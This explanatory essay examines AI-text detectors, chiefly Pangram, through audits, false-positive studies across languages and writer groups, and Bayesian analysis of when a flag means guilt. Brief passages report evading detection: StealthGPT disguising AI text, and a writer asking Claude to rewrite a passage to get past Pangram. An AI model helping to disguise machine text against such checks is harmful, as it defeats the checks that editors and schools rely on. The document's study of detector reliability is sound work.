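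deBoer also set out to write something that Pangram would flag. It took him about fifteen minutes to produce 100 words on free school lunches that came back as 100 per cent AI with high confidence. The founder compared this to putting a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner, since people can fool any classifier if they try. deBoer replied in advance to this objection in his essay, arguing that some people naturally write the way he wrote on purpose, second-language writers and formulaic writers among them. He is right that the experiment shows such prose can come from a person. It can't show how often it does, because he was searching for a failure, and for that one needs a large sample of ordinary writing.

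Pangram released version 4 later that month. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) says the new version is better at finding the boundary between human and AI passages and at recognising AI help scattered through a text. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, it can also distinguish AI-assisted text from text that mixes human and AI passages.

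A sentence's label still depends partly on the text around it, though. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials from November with version 4.1 in which identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. Another trial used a published article that openly credits many passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated it 93 per cent human and classified segments containing some of the credited passages as human with high confidence. The trials are enough to show this effect, but they were few, and the article was a PDF full of references and editorial matter, the sort of document that Pangram advises people to clean up first.

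deBoer worries that people will cut up essays that pass the test until they find a piece that fails. An editor who receives a flagged excerpt should therefore ask for the result on the whole text, and ask how many other excerpts the accuser tried.

### The limit on any detector

Suppose that only three texts were possible, and that people and a model wrote them with these probabilities.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
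|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a person writes it | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability that the model writes it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| The smaller of the two | 10% | 30% | 10% |

A detector that had all these numbers would label A human and C AI, but could only guess at B. The bottom row adds up to 50 per cent, which is the overlap between the two kinds of writing. Total variation distance is 1 minus the overlap, here 0.5. It is 0 when people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both.

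If half of the texts come from each source, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − total variation distance).

In the example this is 25 per cent. A cleverer program can't do better, because text C is the same whether a person or the model wrote it. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues used total variation in this way to argue that there is a limit to how well detection can work, and that the limit falls as machine writing gets closer to human writing.

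Longer texts can raise the maximum accuracy a detector can reach. Suppose a model uses a certain kind of transition in 60 per cent of its paragraphs and people use it in 40 per cent. A detector that relies only on this difference will be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time when given one paragraph. If it classifies 25 paragraphs and goes by the majority, its error rate falls to about 15 per cent, and with 101 to about 2 per cent. Schnell cites work by Chakraborty and colleagues on how much text a detector needs when a real difference persists.

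The calculation assumes that each paragraph is drawn independently from human writing in general, but one person's paragraphs aren't independent. Someone who likes that transition will use it in most of their paragraphs, so a longer sample will increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. Schnell therefore claims only that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse on average. Whether the error shrinks towards zero depends on how the human and machine texts differ.

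The formula for the ceiling doesn't give the size of the overlap, and nobody can measure it for all possible essays. The ceiling therefore doesn't prove that detectors don't work, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If the total variation distance were 0.9998, the best detector would be wrong once in 10,000 texts, so the theorem is compatible with very low published error rates as well as very high ones. Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician and a novelist write differently, and that models differ too. The overlap could be tiny for restaurant reviews and large for formal reports.

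More capable models don't necessarily write more like people, either. Aerts argues that training gives chatbots a persistent preference for clear, helpful prose, which makes them recognisable.

An actual detector may also fall well short of the ceiling. In spring 2026, Pangram was classifying some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Retraining allowed it to use information in the text that the previous version had missed. By the company's own count, version 3.3 was three times better at detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better at detecting Claude Opus 4.7.

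## How often detectors are wrong, and about whose writing

A detector's false positive rate can change with the genre, length and language of the texts tested, and with which labels the tester counts as a flag. In independent tests on English prose, the best commercial detectors have wrongly flagged well under 1 per cent of human-written texts, while some free detectors have wrongly flagged most of them.

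### Two independent audits

In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI) and a free one, RoBERTa. They used 1,992 passages, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on their paper. The originals were human-written texts from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and four language models then produced similar texts.

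RoBERTa wrongly flagged between about 30 and 78 per cent of the human passages, depending on the test. *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, puts the rate for all three commercial detectors below 1 per cent, though the caption to its chart gives a figure of up to about 2 per cent. Pangram made almost no such mistakes. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of under 50 words.

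The commercial detectors differed more in how much AI-generated text they missed. GPTZero missed up to 2 per cent, Pangram 2 to 4 per cent, and Originality.AI 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the model that wrote it. When Jabarian and Imas disguised the AI text with StealthGPT, a program made for that purpose, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of it.

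Jabarian and Imas chose the texts themselves and measured both false positives and false negatives. They also suggest that institutions set a cap on false positives, but 1,992 passages are too few to confirm a very low rate. A detector with a false positive rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on n human texts, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So even if a detector made no mistakes on 1,992 human texts, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15 per cent.

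Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on a larger sample, the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*). Each applicant had submitted at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. They counted every flag in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 admissions rounds as a false positive. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of those applicants could have used it, but probably not many.

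The ranges below cover the three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" as a flag raised Pangram's false positive rate more than tenfold. In 2022, Pangram gave about one in eight applicants at least one "AI" or "mixed" label. An accuser who defends a "mixed" result by quoting Pangram's false positive rate for "AI" alone is therefore using the wrong number.

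The right-hand column also helps to test whether detectors repeatedly mislabel the same people. If every essay in 2020 had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of a wrong "AI" or "mixed" label, about 6.8 per cent of applicants with five essays would have received at least one. The actual figure was 6.3 per cent, and the figures for the other two years were also slightly lower than calculated. If most of the errors had involved the same few applicants, far fewer people would have received a wrong label. Some people may still have a style that Pangram consistently mislabels, but they can't account for most of these errors.

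Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7 per cent, 865 of them from AI to something else. Nobody knows how many of those 865 were human-written. But 2.7 per cent is far higher than Pangram's false positive rate for "AI", so someone who pastes in an untidy document can't assume that the published rate applies.

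### Pangram's claims and Emily Bender's objection

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. In the admissions study, its false positive rate for the "AI" label rounded to 0.1 per cent in two of the three years, so it was at least 5 in 10,000 in those years. That is very low, but several times what the company claims. The researchers used version 3.1, and later versions may be better.

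The company has also reported that version 4 made no false positives on 25,996 student essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of writing by American school pupils. The computational linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, finds this result suspicious. She argues that researchers in her field know a perfect score usually points to a fault in the test. For instance, the test essays may have got into the detector's training data, which would make them easier to classify correctly.

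Leaks of this kind are a real danger with a public collection, especially for a company that looks for human texts its software gets wrong and retrains on them. But Bender doesn't show that it happened here, and zero errors is less surprising than it sounds. A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make 2.6 mistakes on average in 25,996 essays, and would make none about 7 per cent of the time. At 5 in 10,000, it would average 13 mistakes and almost never make none. So if the test was sound, either version 4 is better than version 3.1 or school essays are easier to classify than applications to graduate school. Both are plausible. Application essays tend to be formal and follow a template, and Pangram's own researchers warn that templated writing causes more false positives.

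Bender also complains that Pangram publishes its two kinds of error separately. One of its case studies covers only human essays, and another covers only texts by Google's Gemini models. She is right that neither is enough alone, because a detector could get a perfect score on either one by giving every text the same label. Jabarian and Imas avoided this problem by using human and AI versions of similar passages, and Pangram did well on both.

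Her criticism of another page on Pangram's site is harder to answer. Pangram says there that AI is writing prize-winning fiction, and its only evidence is its own scores for the stories. Nobody has established who or what wrote those stories, so the scores can't show that the detector was right.

### Forty-five forgotten books and *Moby-Dick*

The worry about leaked test data also came up on Reddit during the dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One user pointed out that Pangram had not flagged earlier winners, and another replied that the company had almost certainly trained the software on them. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), by the anonymous organiser of a small online community for romance readers, describes a way to test this. The organiser bought 45 old books that did not seem to exist in digital form, and so should not have been in Pangram's training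 data, then cut off their spines and scanned the pages.

The books contained almost 2.9 million words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments. It labelled one segment as AI and three as AI-assisted. All four contained text that no author had written. The AI program that converted the scans into text had generated tables on blank pages, including one in Chinese in a novel called *Double Duty Nurse*.

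Zero real errors in 8,029 segments is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4 in 10,000. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because hundreds of segments from one novel are not independent. Still, the test makes it very unlikely that Pangram just recognises old books. VeryFinePrint also ran many stories from Royal Road, a site for serialised fiction, through Pangram and found no AI in those from before ChatGPT.

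Whitcomb (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*. He ran 80,000 words of his own writing through Pangram, including two unpublished science-fiction novels from years before ChatGPT, and it flagged none of them. He admits that one person's writing can't show how the software treats other styles.

Markus Brinsa reports a completely different result in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (2026). He and a client put Herman Melville's 1851 novel through Pangram, and 44 per cent of it "landed on the AI side". The software did not accept the whole book at once, so they cut it into blocks, scanned each one and added up the results. Brinsa stresses that the figure depends on this procedure and is not a score that Pangram gave the book.

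Luck can't explain the difference between the two tests, so something about the text or the procedure must have been different. *Moby-Dick* has a little over 200,000 words, or roughly 600 segments of the average length in VeryFinePrint's test. Flagging 44 per cent of them would mean more than 250 errors in one book, compared with none in 45 books.

The way Brinsa cut up the novel may have affected the result, since Freddie deBoer found that he could reverse a verdict by changing how much of an essay he submitted. The file may also have affected it, because digital editions of old books often contain notes, licence text and odd line breaks. Brinsa may also have counted "AI-assisted" blocks as AI. The two tests were seven weeks apart, and Pangram released version 4 in between, so the software may have changed. Or the detector may really be worse at classifying Melville's prose than that of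 *Double Duty Nurse*.

VeryFinePrint's result deserves more weight for now, because it is based on many books and a check of every flag against the scanned page. Brinsa's test would be easy to repeat, since the novel is free online, and anyone who repeats it should publish the blocks, the labels and the version number. If the figure held up, it would be a serious failure, but it would come from a single book and so could not serve as an error rate for writers in general.

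Brinsa also wrote a new passage about something that doesn't exist, using only Grammarly to fix typos and punctuation, and Pangram scored it 100 per cent AI. He then asked Claude to rewrite it to get past Pangram, and the score fell to 74 per cent. If his account is right, the detector gave the human version a higher AI score than the machine's. deBoer's experiments also produced errors of this kind, but the scans of whole books suggest such errors are rare in ordinary prose.

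### People writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. People still cite this figure to defend accused writers, but detectors at that time relied heavily on how predictable a text was. Trained classifiers made far fewer such errors in the *Greyscope* tests.

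The admissions study is more relevant to someone accused in 2026. About half of the applicants came from institutions outside the United States, and 1,580 had reported scores on an English test. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken a language test. However, the applicants were applying to a selective graduate programme, and their English was presumably better than that of most learners.

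In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of the person. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents from Wordvice, a company that edits English texts. Each document had two versions, the non-native author's original and one corrected by a native speaker, so the English changed but the author and the content didn't.

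The error rates are based only on documents from 2018 to 2022. Four detectors that use simple measures of predictability flagged nearly all of the originals. Two trained classifiers, RoBERTa and RADAR, flagged 93 and 88 per cent, and four other detectors flagged less than 1 per cent.

Professional editing made some detectors flag more documents and others fewer. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 per cent of documents before editing and 32 per cent after, while MAGE's share fell from 17 to 8 per cent. (Elsewhere, the paper gives MAGE's fall as 13 points rather than 9, so the size of the effect is uncertain.) A writer who hires an editor to sound less like a machine could therefore end up more likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the reader uses.

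Some of the extreme rates may reflect the test more than the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as AI. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 might work at another threshold. The very low rates are also hard to interpret because the study included no AI-generated texts, so it can't show whether those detectors ever catch any. It also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors wrongly flag non-native authors more often. None of the 13 detectors is a commercial product like Pangram or GPTZero. One of the study's three authors works for Wordvice.

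### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that readers and detectors mistake their writing for AI. One explanation is that autistic people may write more formally or repetitively than others, and so more predictably. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) looked for detector bias against autistic writers in about 60,000 Reddit posts. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text generated by GPT-2, and compared its results on posts from forums for autistic people with its results on posts from general forums on similar subjects.

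The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the first 300 words of longer posts. The rates were then 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. After they allowed for other differences, the odds of a flag were about 50 per cent higher for posts from the autism forums, or about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

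Posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so the detector probably wasn't reacting to predictability, which is the usual explanation.

Chambers and Kelley couldn't tell which posters were autistic, since some people who post in autism forums are not and some who post elsewhere are. Mixing the groups would normally hide part of a real difference, so the true gap may be larger. On the other hand, many of the posts date from after 2020, and some may contain AI-generated text. The bigger limitation is the detector, which is seven years old and very different from the ones editors use now. Neither autistic writers accused because of a Pangram score nor their accusers have a comparable study to cite.

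### Kazakh and lightly edited Arabic

A detector trained on English can wrongly flag most human writing in another language. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, including encyclopedia articles, news and student essays, and ran five popular free detectors on 1,530 of them. The false positive rates were 0, 12, 26, 59 and 81 per cent. The detector that flagged 59 per cent overall flagged 80 per cent of the student reports and essays.

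The detector with no false positives also flagged none of the AI-generated passages, which makes it a real example of the useless detector Bender describes, which calls everything human. When Ozaman adjusted the thresholds to bring false positives down to about 1 per cent, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3 per cent of the AI text.

Ozaman, a native speaker, later checked 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 to be sound. Most of the others were broken or cut off, or read like machine translation. The worst detector still flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so the flawed passages alone don't explain its errors. GPTZero, Originality.AI and Pangram don't list Kazakh among the languages they support, so their results in English can't justify using them on Kazakh text.

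Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, tested Originality.AI on 100 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier. It wrongly flagged 8 of them as AI-written. They then asked ten language models to polish about 10 per cent of each article without changing its meaning. The detector flagged 88 of the 100 articles when Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them, but only 10 when Claude Sonnet 4 had.

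The models were asked to polish the articles slightly, but some changed much more than others. Judging by how many words each polished version shared with the original, Claude replaced roughly 6 per cent of the words, Mistral 21 per cent and Gemma 38 per cent, which is more than a slight polish. Claude's versions passed partly because Claude had changed so little. But the amount of editing can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 both replaced between a fifth and a quarter of the words, yet Originality.AI flagged 77 of the articles polished by GPT-4o and only 24 of those polished by Llama 3.

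Almohaimeed and colleagues count all of these flags as false positives. That is fair if the writers are accused of having AI write the articles, but not if they are accused of using AI at all.

### African English

Jerry Falade's lost book deal prompted an argument that detectors penalise the formal English taught in African schools. *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (2026), an article in the Pan-African Review by Timi Olagunju, points out that schools in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana inherited a British emphasis on correctness and formal composition. A Nigerian graduate may use "whilst", "kindly" and long, balanced sentences because teachers rewarded that style. An American editor may find it stiff, and a detector that treats controlled, predictable prose as artificial may flag it.

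Some African writers see a resemblance between their own prose and ChatGPT's. Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, recalls that a client asked him to redo a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. He concedes that he and the chatbots both tend to write structured, balanced sentences. But the suspicion came from a human reader, and a trained detector won't necessarily flag the same style.

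The Pan-African Review article takes its evidence about detectors from the Stanford study by Liang and colleagues and from ZeroGPT, a detector that attributed almost 98 per cent of the Declaration of Independence to AI. The article acknowledges that newer tools may perform differently.

A blogger who writes as Cremieux used the Review's articles to test whether Pangram misclassifies careful African English as AI writing. If it does, it should have flagged many articles published before chatbots were in common use. Whitcomb reports that Cremieux ran 150 articles from before 2024 and Pangram flagged none. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024, then rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told Cremieux that the company had not trained the software on the magazine's articles, which could otherwise have easily explained why it flagged none of the older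 ones.

There were no errors in 150 articles, so the true error rate for this kind of writing is probably below 2 per cent. That rules out anything like the 61 per cent rate reported in 2023, but a smaller bias is still possible. An error rate of 1 per cent would be a hundred times what Pangram advertises, yet a test of this size would still find no errors about one time in five. The sample came from one magazine of edited non-fiction, so the result may not apply to fiction, which is what Falade and Simbarashe Kundizeza, the Caine Prize winner, write.

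OlongoAfrica's *AI Writes, I Bleed* reports a result consistent with this. Its author expected a detector to flag the most rigid and clumsy parts of their old writing, but it rated them 100 per cent human.

Pangram also rated Olagunju's article as 100 per cent AI, which Whitcomb treats as a joke at Olagunju's expense. That rating is more credible because Pangram did not flag older articles, but it is still only a score, with no evidence of how the article was written. A detector's error rate, however low, also does not address the separate complaint that accusers single out Black writers to test.

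### Which results apply to which detector

Three of these studies happened to use OpenAI's 2019 detector, or a close version of it, with the same threshold of 0.5.

| Human writing tested | Number of texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (Chambers and Kelley) | 59,947 | 1.7% |
| Kazakh passages (Ozaman) | 1,530 | 11.8% |
| Manuscripts by non-native speakers (Park and colleagues) | 104,752 | 93.1% |

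The program would seem fairly safe to someone who saw only the first row. A vendor that quotes one false positive rate for all writing leaves out this variation, and so does a critic who quotes only the worst rate.

The very high false-positive rates all come from free detectors or from ones that measure predictability. Pangram and the current GPTZero have low rates for unedited English in every sizeable test here. Originality.AI falls in between, with very few false positives on English in the Chicago audit but a rate of 8 per cent on Arabic. A client who flags a copywriter's work with an obscure free detector therefore can't defend the result by citing Pangram's record.

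Nearly all of these tests use old writing, so they can't show whether detectors make more mistakes about people who have since picked up habits from chatbots. To measure that, someone would have to watch many people write without AI and then run the detectors on what they wrote.

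## From an error rate to the chance that an accused writer is innocent

A detector's false positive rate can differ greatly from the chance that a flagged writer is honest, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a publisher runs a detector on 20,000 texts. A model wrote 5 per cent of them, or 1,000, and people wrote the other 19,000. The detector flags 95 per cent of the AI-generated texts (950) and 1 per cent of the human-written ones (190). So innocent writers wrote 190 of the 1,140 flagged texts, or 17 per cent.

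Odds give the same answer faster. Before the check, the pile held 1 AI-generated text for every 19 human-written ones. An AI-generated text is 95 times as likely as a human-written one to get a flag, so among the flagged texts the odds are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1. In general,

odds of AI authorship after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the flag is as evidence. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 raises the ratio from 95 to 9,500.

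The table shows how many of the publisher's flags would fall on innocent writers at different base rates, with the detection rate held at 95 per cent.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 of 294 (68%) | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| 5% | 190 of 1,140 (17%) | 2 of 952 (0.2%) |
| 50% | 100 of 9,600 (1%) | 1 of 9,501 (0.01%) |

A flag from the weaker detector is strong evidence in the bottom row but more likely wrong than right in the top row.

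A flag from a bad detector can make a writer more likely to be innocent. Ozaman calculated that if models had written 5 per cent of a set of Kazakh submissions, 93 per cent of one free detector's flags and 97 per cent of another's would be false. A flag from the second detector would therefore raise the chance that a writer is innocent from 95 to 97 per cent. That detector flags 81 per cent of the human-written passages and only about 55 per cent of the AI-generated ones, so its likelihood ratio is below 1.

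### Reading the rate backwards

VeryFinePrint, who scanned the 45 forgotten books, explained Pangram's advertised error rate by saying that if Pangram calls a block of text AI, "there is only a one in ten thousand chance" that a person wrote it. But the rate means that Pangram flags 1 in 10,000 human-written texts, not that 1 in 10,000 flagged texts is human-written.

In the table, the second statement is true only when models wrote half of the texts. At a base rate of 5 per cent, about 1 flagged text in 500 is human-written, 20 times the share when models wrote half. The scanned books are an extreme counterexample because they all predate language models, so any flag on an author's own words would have been wrong. The slip did not affect that test, which measured the false positive rate directly.

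People may mistake a detector's error rate for the chance that an accused writer is innocent because detector tests often use equal numbers of human and AI texts, and in those tests the two figures are roughly equal. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right about 95 per cent of AI texts and 95 per cent of human ones. If half of the essays it checks are AI-generated, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but if 1 per cent are, only 16 per cent of its flags are correct.

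The same problem affects a score that really is a probability. Suppose a company has adjusted its scores on a collection that is half AI-generated and half human-written, so that texts scoring 98 per cent are AI-generated 98 per cent of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. In the publisher's pile, where only 1 text in 20 is AI-generated, the same score would mean odds of 49 to 19, or a 72 per cent chance that the text is AI-generated. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance would be 20 per cent.

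### What the share of flagged texts reveals

Nobody knows the base rate in a real pile of submissions, but an editor can estimate the maximum share of flags that are false without it. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written texts will wrongly flag at most about 1 per cent of the whole pile. If it flags 9 per cent of the pile, at most about 1 flag in 9 is false. This maximum is the false positive rate divided by the share of texts flagged.

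For *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University received in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The detectors wrongly flagged 1 to 2 per cent of them. They flagged about 9 per cent of 305 essays from the following summer. As many as 11 to 22 per cent of those later flags could therefore have been false, a share similar to that in the publisher's pile.

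Flags on admissions essays have since become far more trustworthy. In the study by Isley and colleagues, the share of essays that GPTZero labelled AI with high confidence rose from 9 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2025, although the programme forbade AI. GPTZero gave that label to at most 0.3 per cent of essays written before ChatGPT. About 1 in 100 of the 2025 flags should be false, partly because the detector had improved and partly because many more applicants were using AI. This estimate assumes that GPTZero was no worse at recognising honest applicants in 2025 than in 2022, which nobody has measured.

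International applicants used AI more. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of them in 2025, against 39 per cent of domestic applicants. An admissions officer who strictly applied Bayes' rule would trust a flag more when the applicant is foreign. An honest applicant from abroad would then face a stronger presumption of guilt because of what other people did. With a good detector, the officer doesn't need to treat the two groups differently. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and base rates of 20 and 40 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the flags are correct in both groups.

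Even if a detector never flagged human-written text, some accusations would still be wrong. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) discusses the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which rejected 18 per cent of its submissions without review because Pangram had labelled them fully AI-generated. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate Pangram advertises, at most 1 in 180 of those rejections would be wrong about whether AI wrote the text.

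But Hullman thinks that readers of research care more about who had the ideas. She imagines that 40 per cent of authors write their own papers, 40 per cent leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20 per cent have their own ideas and get AI to write them up. She says these percentages are guesses. A perfect detector would flag the last two groups, and both would have broken NeurIPS's rule, which asked for papers "substantially written by human authors". But anyone who called a flagged author a fraud with no ideas of their own would be wrong a third of the time.

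### Two hundred articles by one honest writer

A 1 per cent error rate is a small risk to a writer who submits one article. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest writer submits 200 articles without a false flag is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13 per cent. So 87 per cent of honest writers with 200 articles would get at least one false flag. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, only 2 per cent would.

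These figures depend on what counts as one check. deBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT appeared. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false flags on whole posts is 0.12. But he points out that an accuser can also submit single paragraphs. At 15 paragraphs per post, he has published about 18,000, which raises the expected number of false flags to 1.8 and the chance of at least one to 83 per cent. The true risk may be higher, because a detector has less text to analyse in a paragraph than in a whole post. VeryFinePrint made a similar estimate for Stephen King, whose 11 million or so published words would fill about 32,000 of Pangram's segments, of which about three would be flagged as AI. One flagged segment would be hardly noticeable in a full report on a novel, but someone could post a screenshot of that page alone.

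However, a detector's errors on one writer's articles are not fully independent, because the detector reacts to style and a writer's style persists. Suppose the detector never falsely flags 98 per cent of honest writers, but flags half the articles by the other 2 per cent because of their style. The average false positive rate is still 1 per cent. Over 200 articles each, only 2 per cent of honest writers would ever get a false flag, rather than the 87 per cent expected if errors were independent, but each writer in that 2 per cent would get about 100 false flags.

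Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. The false flags in the admissions study were spread across people almost as widely as they would be if each error were independent. But the study had only five essays from each person, and a small group with styles especially prone to false flags would barely affect its totals. Similarly, the small average difference that Chambers and Kelley found between autism forums and other forums could come from a slight extra risk for everyone or from a few people whose posts the detector flags constantly.

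Moira Olmsted may be one of the few writers who are falsely flagged. Davalos and Yin report that she had to write three reading summaries a week for an online course at Central Methodist University in 2023. She got a zero for one because a detector had flagged it, and her teacher said her work had been flagged at least once before. Olmsted denied using AI and explained that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. The university changed the grade, but the teacher warned her that another flag would count as plagiarism.

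That warning gives another flag much more weight as evidence than the earlier flags. But if her style caused those, it would probably cause more. On the publisher's numbers, the odds of AI authorship after one flag are 5 to 1. Suppose that a writer who uses AI does so every time. If errors are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, raising them to 475 to 1. But if honest writers who get one false flag have a 50 per cent chance of another, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9. The odds are then 9.5 to 1, and the chance that the writer is innocent is still nearly 10 per cent.

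Checking the text with a second detector helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares detectors' flags on web pages from 2019 to 2021, before capable language models. In the samples that Pangram 4 scored, no page got a false flag from both detectors. But the expected number of such pages was 0.2 or fewer even if the errors were unrelated, so finding none is little evidence of whether they are related. On texts that did involve AI, the detectors tended to catch or miss the same ones. Disagreement between detectors therefore helps an accused writer more, because an AI-generated text that one detector catches is usually easy for the other to catch too.

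### Why somebody ran the check

The odds before a flag depend on how the text reached the detector.

When an institution screens every document it receives, the base rate is the share of all those documents that AI wrote, and even a low error rate can wrongly flag many people. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives an early example. The university had submitted 75,000 student papers in 2022 to Turnitin, a company that checks academic work. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1 per cent for its new AI detector, so the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of those papers.

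Almost all flags on papers from 2022 would have been false, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. If models had written a tenth of the papers and the detector had caught 95 per cent of those, there would have been about 7,100 correct flags and 675 false ones. The share of flags that were false would have fallen to 9 per cent, but their number would hardly have changed. A university needs the share to judge an individual flag and the number to decide whether to screen at all.

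If a complaint is informative, the check that follows starts from higher odds of AI authorship. The frequent ChatGPT users whom Russell and colleagues tested were 28 times as likely to call a text AI-written when it was as when a person had written it. Suspicion from such a reader would raise a 5 per cent chance of AI authorship to about 60 per cent. A urologist's suspicion, with a ratio of 1.3 instead of 28, would raise it to 6 per cent, and a complaint made only because someone dislikes the writer's politics should leave it at 5. A detector's flag then raises the odds by less than its usual factor of 95, because the reader's judgment and the detector's are not independent.

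Such a check can be right. Press Gazette notes that readers were speculating about whether Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for his column before he confirmed that he had.

An accuser who searches a writer's back catalogue for an article that a detector flags has much weaker evidence than a screenshot of that one result would lead readers to believe. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written articles and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 200 articles for 87 per cent of honest writers. Even if it also flagged at least one article by every writer who uses AI, finding a flagged article would multiply the odds that the writer used AI by only 1.15.

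An accuser may suspect that the writer used AI just once, without knowing where. Exactly one flag in 200 articles would occur for about 27 per cent of wholly honest writers and 14 per cent of writers who used AI in exactly one article, so a single flag favours the honest explanation. Searching divides the likelihood ratio by roughly the number of articles searched, and 95 ÷ 200 is about a half. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 9,500 ÷ 200, or about 47, so a single flag from a very good detector is still serious evidence.

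This division doesn't apply to an editor who already had a reason to doubt that particular article. For everyone else, the clean results are part of the evidence. Someone who had AI write half of 200 articles should get about 95 flags, not one flag and 199 clean results. deBoer argues that an accusation should come from a large investigation of a writer's work. He doesn't say how many passages his own accuser tried before finding one that Pangram flagged.

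Reporting how many articles were checked makes a search much fairer, because readers can then estimate how many flags are false, which they can't do from screenshots of the flagged articles alone. Albergotti reported that Pangram labelled ten of 310 guest opinion articles as AI. At Pangram's advertised error rate, 310 human-written articles would produce 0.03 false flags on average, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 they would produce 0.3. Most of the ten labels are therefore probably right.

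### Choosing the error rate first

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, whose audit compared four detectors, propose that an institution start by setting a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*, the institution then finds the threshold score that keeps the detector within the cap and checks how much AI-generated text scores too low to be flagged. If it can't accept missing that much, it needs a better detector or a looser cap.

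The publisher might collect 10,000 human-written manuscripts from before ChatGPT and cap the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent. It would run the detector on all of them and set the threshold so that only the ten highest-scoring manuscripts were flagged. Then it would test the detector on texts known to be AI-generated. Say the detection rate drops from 95 to 80 per cent. In the pile of 20,000, the publisher would catch 800 AI-generated texts instead of 950, but it would wrongly flag 19 writers instead of 190.

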